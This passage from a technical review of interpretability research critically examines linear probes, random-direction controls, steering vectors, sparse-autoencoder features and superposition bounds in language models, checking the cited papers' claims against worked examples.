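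The film reviews show this in three dimensions. Grouping "Loved it" with "A dull evening", and the other two reviews together, makes no sense. But a probe can still separate the two groups using only the third number, which is 1 for both reviews in the first group and 3 for both in the second.

In 1965, Cover counted how many labellings a linear probe can still fit when there are more examples. For N points in general position, the number is

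$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

A linear probe with a bias term can separate all 2ᴺ labellings of N examples in general position in d dimensions up to N = d + 1, and exactly half of them at N = 2(d + 1). In 4,096 dimensions, the halfway point is 8,194 examples. A probe can separate practically every labelling of 7,500 examples and practically none of 9,000.

Perfect training accuracy on a few thousand examples is thus no evidence that the network encodes the concept. In practice, probes may fit random labels less than perfectly, because activations vary very little in many directions. Using those directions takes large weights, which most training procedures penalise.

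### Separating single points and whole classes

A different result covers far more points than dimensions, but it separates only one point at a time. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, consider M independent random points spread evenly through a ball in n dimensions. With probability of at least 1 − ϑ, a plane can cut off every single point from all the others, as long as

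$$M^2 < \tfrac{2}{3}\,\vartheta\, 2^{n/2}$$

In 100 dimensions with ϑ = 0.01, this allows 2.7 million points. By Cover's formula, a probe in 100 dimensions can fit only half of all labellings of 202 points.

The reason is that nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to its surface. In a ball of radius 1, each point x near the surface has a cap around it, cut off by a plane that is perpendicular to the line from the centre to x and 0.71 from the centre. This cap contains less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the ball's volume. Even with 2.7 million points, the chance that any of them falls into another's cap is about 0.3%.

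Gorban and Tyukin wanted to correct individual errors of an AI system without disturbing its other behaviour. For probes, the theorem implies that some direction nearly always separates one example from a large collection, whatever the example is about. But the theorem assumes that the points are independent and evenly spread, or, in another version they prove, that their coordinates are independent and bounded. Activations with a low effective dimension are far from meeting these assumptions. In ten dimensions, the formula gives no guarantee even for two points.

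Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, extends the idea to two classes, such as pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, whose activations each lie near a low-dimensional surface. Zhang concludes that the two classes become linearly separable with high probability once the dimension is large enough. The theorem assumes that coordinates are independent, that each class's total variance stays below a fixed bound as the dimension grows, that the class means differ, and that the probe's direction is not perpendicular to the difference between those means.

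This can't be true in general. Suppose two classes differ only in the average of their first number, which is 0 in one class and 0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. All other numbers are zero. These classes meet every condition, but adding more zeros doesn't make them easier to tell apart.

The proof keeps the gap between the projected means fixed while the spread around them shrinks. Along a random direction, both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the ratio between them stays at roughly

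$$\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}}$$

where Δμ is the difference between the class means and tr Σ is the total variance within a class. Zhang acknowledges that random directions nearly miss the difference between the means, and suggests starting from that difference and adding noise. But the spread along the difference itself need not shrink at all. Whether a probe can separate two classes therefore remains a question about the data, and a high dimension doesn't answer it.

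### Held-out accuracy and shuffled labels

Accuracy on held-out examples is still informative. If the labels are coin flips, the probe can't use what it learned in training to predict new ones, so its expected accuracy on held-out examples is 50% in any number of dimensions. With 200 held-out examples, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 70% would be nearly six standard deviations above chance.

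A shuffled-label control repeats the whole procedure with randomly permuted labels. It mainly helps detect mistakes in the procedure. For example, if a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best result on 200 test examples, that result can reach about 57% accuracy even with shuffled labels.

A probe can do well by memorising words if the same words occur in the training and test examples, and ordinary label shuffling does not detect this. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control that gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. A probe that memorises words can predict these random labels well even on held-out sentences, so only accuracy above that score counts as evidence for the concept.

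Good held-out accuracy shows that a probe can read the concept from the activations, but not that the probe's direction is special, because random directions can also reach high accuracy. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect a concept using only each activation's component along a random direction. Over 11 concepts and four models, accuracy on test prompts averaged 66% to 68% across layers, and 87% to 95% at the best layer for each concept. Directions from trained probes averaged 93% to 97% across layers.

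The ratio above explains most of this. When the distance between the class means equals the typical distance of an activation from its own class mean, the ratio is 1, and a random direction classifies about 65% of examples correctly on average, in any number of dimensions. Choosing the best of many layers raises that accuracy further. The concepts were also easy to classify; one was whether a prompt asks for C++ or Python code.

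A probe can also generalise well and still track something other than its label. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* tests this with pairs of correct and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. One set of probes was trained on pairs where the model preferred the correct answer, and another on pairs where it preferred the wrong one. The labels marked the correct answer in both cases. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the first set did better than a baseline that chose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, and the second set did worse than that baseline on the same test questions.

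Other probes in that paper were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to rank them by the probability the model assigned to each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the answer they ranked highest was correct 70% to 83% of the time in four models, compared with 50% to 65% for the log-probability baseline. The models often assign high probability to correct answers, so a direction for probability looks like a direction for correctness until a test separates the two.

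*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports a similar confusion for an intervention. In three models that judged whether sums were correct, changing activations within a small subspace could correct wrong judgements. The subspace appeared to encode the model's own prediction, although the intervention had suggested that it encoded arithmetic truth. On held-out sums, a probe of the subspace for the model's prediction was always right, while a probe for the truth did no better than chance.

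### What a random vector should do

To predict what a random vector does when added to an activation, let f be a single number computed from the model's output, such as the log-odds of a positive word over a negative one. Its gradient g points in the direction in which f rises fastest. For a small strength α, adding a unit vector u changes f by about

$$\alpha\, g\cdot u = \alpha\,\|g\|\cos\angle(g,u)$$

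For a random u, the cosine with the gradient of f is typically about 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector therefore changes f by about 1/64 as much as a vector of the same length along the gradient. It would need to be 64 times as long to have the same effect, and the linear approximation is unlikely to hold at that length.

A steering vector v can work without pointing along the gradient g. If its cosine with g is 0.25, it is still 16 times as effective as a typical random vector. If we add a random vector of the same length to v, the sum points about 45 degrees away from v, but its effect on f typically differs from v's by only a sixteenth. Even if we shrink the sum back to the length of v, it keeps about 71% of v's effect.

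If a steering vector works better than random vectors of equal length, its direction matters, but a huge number of other directions would pass the same test. All of them share a component along the gradient, and their other components can be almost anything.

### Experiments with random directions

Turner and colleagues mainly compared activation addition with no steering, so those comparisons don't show what an arbitrary vector of the same length would do. There is still indirect evidence that the direction mattered, because the words whose probability the wedding vector raised most were mainly about weddings, and there is no reason to expect a random vector to do the same.

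As a control for Angular Steering, Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a random plane, which had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. However, in 4,096 dimensions, an activation's projection onto a random plane is only about 2% as long as the activation, so even a half-turn in that plane moves the activation by about 4% of its length. A move that small may have no effect in any direction, so a fairer control would move the activation as far as the steering rotation does.

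Hsu and colleagues tested random directions at a strength chosen by the same search as for directions from trained probes. They also tested a version in which the strength varies. It replaces the fixed α with

$$\alpha(x) = c\cdot x + b$$

where c is a vector of weights, learned separately for each layer from ten examples of the desired output. The table gives the average score on 11 tasks, such as translating or reasoning step by step without instructions to do so.

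| Model | No steering | Random direction, fixed strength | Probe direction, fixed strength | Random direction, varying strength | Probe direction, varying strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 32.0 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22 | 35.6 | 74.4 | 65.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 24.7 | 73.8 | 63.1 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 | 22.9 | 51.3 | 46.5 | 58.9 |

At a fixed strength, random directions had little effect. This fits the gradient argument, although the 13-point gain in the 70-billion-parameter model is larger than one would expect. With a varying strength, random directions worked nearly as well as the fixed-strength probe directions, and better in Qwen. Even changing a single coordinate at each layer gave 64% to 67% in the three larger models.

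A likely explanation is that the gradient changes from token to token, so a push along a random direction sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. These effects mostly cancel when the strength is fixed, but a learned strength can change sign and size for each token at every layer. The thousands of learned weights that set the strength then contain the information about the task, so the direction itself doesn't need to be related to the concept.

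The most careful comparison at equal length gave different results for two models. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used function vectors, which average the outputs of attention heads that matter for a task. The task was translating English into Spanish for Llama and changing verbs from present to past tense for Qwen. They ran each model on prompts with scrambled examples, added the vector at one layer and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the right answer. A score of 1 means the log-odds moved as far as when they copied in the activations from a correct prompt at that layer and all later ones.

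| Vector added, all of equal length | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Three other non-random vectors | at most 0.085 | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random vector | at most 0.085 | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked, but in Qwen all three non-random alternatives worked better than it did. Two of them came from the difference between correct and scrambled prompts for the same task, so their success is unsurprising. The third was the function vector of a different task, and its success is hard to reconcile with the idea that the task's own vector encodes the past tense. The random vector also had about a third of the effect of the task's own vector.

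The vectors were 26 times as long as the natural difference between correct and scrambled prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen, which may explain why the gradient argument predicts so little here. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the natural length, their scores fell to 0.017 and 0.007. Copying in the real activation from a correct prompt at that one layer also had almost no effect, so the long vectors did not work by recreating the model's natural state at that layer.

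They also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a puzzle with eight states and write down the state after each move. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the activation but left the written text alone. If later layers use the edited value, the model should apply the next move to it. It did so in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the puzzle, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

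A function vector for the first version of the puzzle also produced the target state in 64% of cases, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit. Someone who looked only at the answers might have concluded that both edits changed the same internal variable.

Other work on function vectors supports the same conclusion. According to *Causality ≠ Invariance*, function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes vectors that steer tasks with more than 90% accuracy but give incoherent words when projected onto the vocabulary. In ten cases, steering worked but linear decoding failed. A small nonlinear probe, checked with Hewitt and Liang's control, recovered the information in five of them, and no decoder succeeded in the other five.

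### The non-identifiability result

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn the idea that many vectors work equally well into a theorem. Let o(x) be the list of scores, called logits, that the model gives to all possible next tokens. For a small strength α,

$$o(x+\alpha v) \approx o(x) + \alpha J v$$

where each row of the matrix J is the gradient of one logit. If some vector v₀ other than zero satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v, and no test of the outputs can tell which of them represents the concept.

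The algebra is correct, but such a v₀ may not exist. A language model has many more possible tokens than dimensions, so J has more rows than columns and need not map any nonzero vector exactly to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J's *effective* rank is low, which makes some effects small but not zero. J also differs between prompts, so a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

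They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v as the difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts at the middle layer. They steered with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and had classifiers score the outputs for the trait.

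They expressed the difference in scores as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and it was below 0.2 for every trait. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, d slightly exceeded 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

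The gradient argument predicts this for any single score, whether or not J sends anything to zero. The outputs still differed, as the logits show. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moved them by another 40.9. Over all ten combinations, the added vector moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as v had, whereas a vector satisfying Jv₀ = 0 would have hardly moved them.

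Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that *replacing* v with a random vector changed the logits even more. Adding the perpendicular vector caused only 47% to 73% of that change, which they take as support for equivalence. But replacing v with a perpendicular vector of the same length moves it √2 times as far as adding that vector does, so a model equally sensitive to every direction would give 1/√2, or 71%. All five values for Qwen are between 67% and 73%. The values for Llama are lower, so that model may show a real effect.

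Their estimate of how many directions have no effect is also doubtful. They looked for directions along which the activations for 200 prompts hardly vary, but 200 activations can vary in at most 199 independent directions out of thousands. As with COAST, the variance of activations along a direction doesn't show how strongly the output responds to changes along that direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference of means with the direction of greatest variance over the same prompts. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but trait scores differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations when steering with one or the other. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions and still gave similar scores. Both may steer sentiment equally well, or neither may have moved the score much. In a further test on familiar prompts, steering with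 v and with v plus a perpendicular vector gave scores that differed by about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this difference to noisy classifiers, although Cohen's d already divides by the noise.

Their broader conclusion doesn't depend on these details. They write that the limitation is "representational, not functional", meaning that steering vectors do change behaviour, but that this doesn't show where the network represents the concept. The gradient argument is enough to establish this for any test of a single trait.

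Requiring more of a vector than an effect on the trait can narrow the choice. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on Park, Choe and Veitch's result that only one direction may remain if a steering vector must also leave every separable concept unchanged. Adding a random vector to v would usually break that requirement. In the logit measurements, side effects can also distinguish vectors that look equivalent on the trait.

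*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* gives more direct evidence that a steering vector may not represent its label. It averages the difference between correct and wrong answers in Gemma-3-4B and adds the resulting vector to new questions about social bias and safety. The vector strengthened the model's existing preference, whether that was for the correct answer or the wrong one.

### Steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features

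Researchers can compare a steering vector with an independent estimate of the concept's direction instead of judging it by its effects. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of many thousands, provide such estimates. These directions are called features, and researchers label each one by reading the texts that activate it.

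In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the features for their own concepts, using 950 concepts, four ways of making the vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among a vector's top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour most but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

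This failure would be striking if the features were reliable. Suppose the autoencoder has 16,384 features, a common number, and we rank them by their cosine with the steering vector. If the other features pointed in random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of about 0.06 would usually be enough to place a feature in the top 20. Even a weak link between the vector and the concept should therefore put a feature for that concept in the top 20, unless many other features fit the vector better.

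The vectors are probably partly at fault. The features they did align with were mostly for formatting and syntax, which suggests that the examples with and without the concept also differed in layout or sentence structure. A difference of means picks up such differences, just as it picked up topics in the skewed AxBench data. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) likewise treats the difference between two activations as a mixture of several overlapping concepts.

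But the problem may also be with the features. The list may lack a feature for the concept, split the concept into narrower features, or mislabel a feature. The autoencoder also learned from whole activations rather than differences between them. It usually can't give a feature a negative weight, so it can't represent the "minus hate" in a "love minus hate" vector.

Sparse-autoencoder features don't have a better record as concept directions either. Wu and colleagues, who introduced AxBench in 2025, found that these features were not competitive with simpler methods at detecting or steering its concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) points out that studies usually steer one concept at a time, which leaves open whether separate features can be steered independently.

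The near-perpendicular vectors from gradient descent don't clearly favour either explanation. Training moves a vector towards whatever the later layers respond to, while an autoencoder's features describe the parts that make up the activations. In the film review example, a sentiment signal that doesn't affect later layers would appear in the activations but not in a trained steering vector. The two directions could therefore differ even if both methods worked perfectly.

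A control with a known answer would help separate these possibilities. One could add a chosen feature to half of a set of activations, compute a steering vector from the two halves, and check whether the test finds that feature. The failures on real concepts would be evidence against the steering vectors or the feature labels if the test found the added feature, but would provide little evidence about either if it didn't.

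## Representing more concepts than there are dimensions

A space with d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A language model whose activations have 4,096 numbers surely distinguishes more than 4,096 concepts, so if each concept has its own direction, some directions must overlap. Superposition means storing more concept directions than there are dimensions by letting some of them overlap. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed it in 2022, partly to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

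How much this overlap disturbs steering depends on its size.

### Two concepts in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two concepts in one dimension. The activation is a single number h. Concept A adds 1 to it and concept B subtracts 1. We can read A as h when h is positive and B as −h when h is negative, and treat each as absent otherwise. This readout is wrong only when both concepts are present, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each concept independently occurs in 1% of inputs, both occur together in one of every 10,000 inputs on average, and the readout explains 99% of the variance of each concept.

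The best purely linear readout explains only 50% of the variance, however rare the concepts are, because the −1 that B produces also changes its output. A linear classifier with a threshold at 0.5 does much better and makes mistakes only when both concepts occur together. So two concepts can share one dimension as long as they rarely occur together and the readout can set small or negative values to zero.

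### How many directions fit

Exponentially many directions can be nearly perpendicular. If we fill two vectors of d numbers with random signs, the chance that their cosine exceeds μ in size is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). Among m such vectors there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so a set without any such pair must exist as long as

$$m < e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

In 4,096 dimensions, this bound guarantees about 28,000 directions with all pairwise cosines below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with all pairwise cosines below 0.2. Constructions based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 give the same exponential growth.

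Arranging the directions carefully can't reduce their average overlap much below that of random directions. Shi and colleagues review a classical result that the mean squared cosine among m unit vectors in d dimensions is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.0153, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. In the trained toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the overlaps came close to this minimum.

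### Interference between active concepts

Suppose an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. Reading concept i along its own direction gives

$$s_i\cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(s_i\cdot s_j)$$

where z is the strength. The sum is interference from the other active concepts. If k of them have strength 1 and their directions are random, each term has variance 1/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d).

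The table gives figures for 4,096 dimensions. The last column assumes 100,000 absent concepts and a threshold of 0.5 for counting a concept as present.

| Active concepts k | Interference | Absent concepts read as present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 16,000 |

With 100 active concepts, the readout produces almost as many false detections as true ones, even though the noise is only 0.16. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces false detections to fewer than one on average, but the readout then misses about 3% of the active concepts. With 1,000 active concepts, no threshold works well.

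The same arithmetic applies to steering. Adding αs changes the reading of every other concept by about α/64, which is as much interference as α² more active concepts would cause. Steering at five times a concept's usual strength therefore shifts other readings by about 0.08, as much as activating 25 unrelated concepts would. Shifting the reading of a typical unrelated concept by 0.5 would require steering at 32 times the usual strength.

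### Linear representation and linear access

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation x is a sum of concept vectors aᵢ, each weighted by the concept's strength zᵢ, so x = Σ zᵢaᵢ. Linear accessibility means that each concept also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·x equals zᵢ to within ε. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store m concepts if any k of them can be active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1.

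| Readout | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Non-linear | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear | k² log m are enough |
| Linear | (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. The other two rows are new results, and the last requires m to exceed about 5k³/ε². The number of dimensions required depends only on the logarithm of the number of concepts, so a layer can store exponentially many. It depends much more strongly on how many concepts are active at once. Ten times as many active concepts require nearly a hundred times as many dimensions with linear readout, compared with about ten times as many with non-linear recovery.

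The k² comes from the worst case. If no two concept vectors have a cosine above μ, the readout error is at most kμ, which it approaches when all the overlaps push the same way. Keeping the error below ε therefore requires μ = ε/k, and the counting formula above then gives

$$d \approx \frac{4k^2\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For a million concepts and ε = 0.5, this construction supports only four active concepts in 4,096 dimensions. It needs 22,000 dimensions for ten active concepts and 2.2 million for 100.

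This is consistent with the noise of only 0.16 for 100 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions, because the guarantee has to cover every combination of concepts, while the noise figure describes typical combinations, in which positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. Real texts may fall between the typical and worst cases, because their concepts are usually related, and related concepts might well overlap in the same direction.

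The lower bound shows that the k² is unavoidable for any choice of vectors. The matrix of all products bᵢ·aⱼ has rank at most d, and a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have some sizeable entries elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply this to every large subset of the concepts and use a theorem about graphs to find one probe that responds noticeably to 2k other concepts. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so activating k of those concepts together pushes the error above ε. They also prove that adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to the probe doesn't substantially reduce the number of dimensions needed.

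Non-linear recovery needs fewer dimensions because it can search for the combination of concepts that reproduces x with the smallest total strength. A single transformer layer can't easily do this search, so the linear bounds are probably more relevant to what the next layer can use.

### Concept vectors can overlap without interfering

The bounds depend on the dot products between probes and concept vectors. Suppose the concept vectors in a two-dimensional space are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". Their cosine is 0.6, but the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read "cat" and "happy", respectively, without interference. Adding the cat vector raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. If later layers read the activation with these probes, the large overlap between the concept vectors causes no off-target effect.

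With more concepts than dimensions, the probes can't cancel every overlap, but they can still cancel large ones. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case from nearly perpendicular vectors c₁, …, c_m, a* and b*:

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*$$

With λ = 3, any two concept vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, while a concept's vector and its probe have a cosine of 0.1. The probes still work because a* and b* are nearly perpendicular. Adding aᵢ raises the reading of concept i by about 1 and barely changes the others. Steering with the probe bᵢ instead raises the reading of concept i by 10 and every other reading by 9, so an accurate probe can be a poor steering vector.

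This construction needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if all concept and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, each concept's vector must nearly coincide with its probe, and different concepts must be nearly perpendicular. Nobody knows whether real networks are closer to this case or to the construction with long vectors.

### When the dictionary of concepts is unique

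Output tests can't single out one steering vector as the concept, but the activations themselves might. The same three researchers take up this possibility in a paper from October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They call a list of directions, together with the strengths it assigns to each input, a dictionary, and they prove that under three conditions only one efficient dictionary fits the activations:

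- Every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, with no negative strengths.
- No combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. Formally, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where the columns of A are the directions.
- For every set of K concepts, there are inputs that vary their strengths freely.

Three vectors of equal length in a plane, 120° apart, show why the second condition matters. They add up to zero, so no readout can distinguish an activation with all three concepts at equal strength from one with none.

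If the conditions hold, no other dictionary with the same M and K fits, and neither does any dictionary that uses fewer concepts per input. A smaller dictionary would have to use at least 2K concepts on some inputs. Peng and colleagues call the directions in the unique dictionary atomic features. The theorem doesn't show that real networks have them, and the third condition is hard to meet because it includes combinations of concepts that no text contains.

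It fails for hierarchies in particular. Suppose "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, and their directions are a and g. Then for any λ ≥ 0,

$$z_{\text{animal}}\,a + z_{\text{dog}}\,g = (z_{\text{animal}}+\lambda z_{\text{dog}})\,a + z_{\text{dog}}\,(g-\lambda a)$$

Both sides use two concepts and no negative strengths, so we can't tell from the activations whether the dog direction is g or g − λa. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary still recovers *when* each concept is active. But steering requires the direction itself, and adding g changes the activation along "animal" by a different amount than adding g − λa.

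They test the theory with sparse autoencoders, which learn such dictionaries from activations. If atomic features exist, a small autoencoder should find the most common ones, and larger autoencoders should find these again along with rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the autoencoders with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger autoencoder.

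A match required a cosine of at least 0.7, far above chance. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, so a match doesn't mean the autoencoders learned exactly the same direction. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the residual stream, where most steering takes place.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (ICML 2026) argues that overlap between concepts makes steering unpredictable for individual inputs. It starts with an example where concepts can't be controlled perfectly independently. Flipping the sign of a point's x, y or z coordinate gives three independent concepts. Their directions are perpendicular in three dimensions, but no inner product makes all three perpendicular in two dimensions.

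The counterexample is correct, but two dimensions make the problem look much worse than it is. Among three directions in a plane, at least one pair must have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value. In general, d + 1 directions in d dimensions can be arranged so that every pair has a cosine of absolute value 1/d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.00024, so one extra concept is no problem in a language model of that width. The typical overlap rises to 1/√d only with a very large number of extra concepts.

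The hypothesis describes steering separately for each input. Let r be the input's activation and r_c an activation from which the model produces fluent text expressing the target concept c. The difference v_d = r_c − r is the *central axis* for this input. Many concepts contribute to v_d, and each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel because the contributions add up to v_d.

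The part of the target concept perpendicular to the axis and the main direction of all other concepts' perpendicular parts then define a *normal plane*. A steering vector has a component along the axis, a component in this plane and a remainder. The first pushes towards the concept, and the angle of the second determines how well that works. If the second lies in a *sensitive sector* of the plane, the target concept outweighs the others and appears easily, but in other sectors the other concepts delay or suppress it.

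The parts perpendicular to v_d cancel whether or not the contributions overlap. For example, the contributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular to each other and sum to v_d = (1, 1). Their parts perpendicular to v_d are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which also cancel. We can therefore draw such a cylinder around any input in any network, and only the claims about sectors could be wrong.

The paper claims that the size of the component in the normal plane is predictable but the sector is not. It supports the first claim by arguing that we can compute the part of the steering vector perpendicular to the axis. But in a model with 4,096 dimensions, that part can point anywhere in a 4,095-dimensional space, and the normal plane has only two dimensions. The proof shows only that the gradients of the two squared lengths never point in opposing directions, which isn't enough to calculate one length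 from the other.

If all concepts can be active at once with any strength, having more concepts than dimensions means that many combinations of strengths produce the same v_d. The argument for the second claim is that the sector depends on the combination, so v_d and the steering vector can't determine it. But superposition works only if few concepts are active, and then the combination can be unique. If each of the two activations contains at most k concepts, v_d involves at most 2k, and compressed sensing can exactly recover their strengths if the concept directions are suitable. The sector is then hard to predict only because we don't know the concept directions, which is a weaker claim than the paper's claim that the uncertainty is "intrinsic".

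### Experiments on 100 concepts

The experiments used 100 concepts from AxBench and the models Gemma-2B, LLaMA-2-7B and later Qwen2.5-14B. To look for the cylinder, the researchers optimised steering vectors for individual inputs at 20 lengths, from 0.1 to 2 times the length of v_d. In Gemma, the main direction of variation among the 20 vectors accounted for 79% of their variance on average, and the first three directions accounted for 95%. The researchers used the first direction as the axis and the next two as the normal plane. But every optimisation started from a multiple of v_d, so one direction would probably dominate even if the hypothesis were false.

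They then steered to points throughout the cylinder and measured the loss, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce the target text and less likely to produce its original answer.

| Range of the average loss | Optimised cylinder | Random cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Around the normal plane | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The angle in the plane matters more in the optimised cylinder than in a random one, as the hypothesis predicts. Its average effect is only about a twelfth of the effect of moving along the axis, though averaging may hide larger effects for individual inputs. The random cylinder is also a rather weak control, since random directions usually have little effect on a model's output.

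In another test, the researchers shrank the part of an ordinary steering vector that is perpendicular to the input's axis. Higher strengths were then needed both for the concept to appear and for the text to break down. That fits the hypothesis, but shrinking one part also shortens the whole vector, and a shorter vector would have both effects under almost any theory.

To test whether the axis determines the size of the component in the plane, they fitted a formula based on the angle between the steering vector and v_d to steering success. As predicted, the correlation had a single peak as they varied the formula's exponents, but other smooth relationships could also produce a single peak.

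The main evidence that sectors are unpredictable is the near-zero correlation between how similar two inputs' v_d are and how much the inputs differ in the steering strength needed before the concept appears (−0.034 in Gemma and 0.019 in Qwen). If v_d determined the sector, inputs with similar v_d should need similar strengths. The result shows that v_d is a poor guide to the required strength, but it doesn't show that sectors are the reason. The correlation would also be near zero if the measurements were noisy or if something other than v_d decided the outcome.

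### Random overlap or related concepts?

Overlap of order 1/√d between concept directions is too small to explain most steering failures. Steering at moderate strength shifts each unrelated concept slightly, and such small shifts can have little effect on later layers. The overlaps in documented failures are much larger. In the AxBench test with skewed topics, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, more than 50 times the typical chance value in 4,096 dimensions.

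Steering can also shift related concepts together. Suppose a later layer adds up the readings of 20 concepts related to the target. If each concept's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the steering vector, steering with strength α changes the sum by 4α. With random overlaps in 4,096 dimensions, the sum would typically change by about 0.07α.

A network can benefit from letting related concepts overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. Words that often occur together got overlapping directions, because one is evidence for the other. For example, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better from the whole passage than from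 the word alone. Related words clustered most strongly when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

This kind of overlap helps when reading concepts but is bad for steering. In ordinary text, a mention of December makes Christmas more likely. If we add the December direction to the activations for a passage about July, the reading for Christmas also rises, although nothing in the passage supports it.

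Peng and colleagues, however, have evidence that the overlap may come from the size of the autoencoder and not from the network. They compared autoencoder features for words starting with "a" with features for two-letter beginnings such as "ap" and "ad". The median cosine between these directions was 0.144 in an autoencoder with 32,768 features, but 0.008, well within chance, in one with 131,072. They argue that a small autoencoder merges the shared "a" direction into each of the narrower features, while a large one stores it separately. They tested only one family of features, all about spelling, so the result may not carry over to concepts such as December and Christmas.

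Steering vectors can overlap even if atomic features hardly do. A difference of means between texts about dogs and general text contains both "animal" and "dog", and the same method for cats gives "animal" and "cat". If these parts are perpendicular and equally long, the two steering vectors have a cosine of 0.5. Comparing with texts about other animals instead of general text would remove most of the shared part, but no choice of examples can remove the 1/√d overlap.

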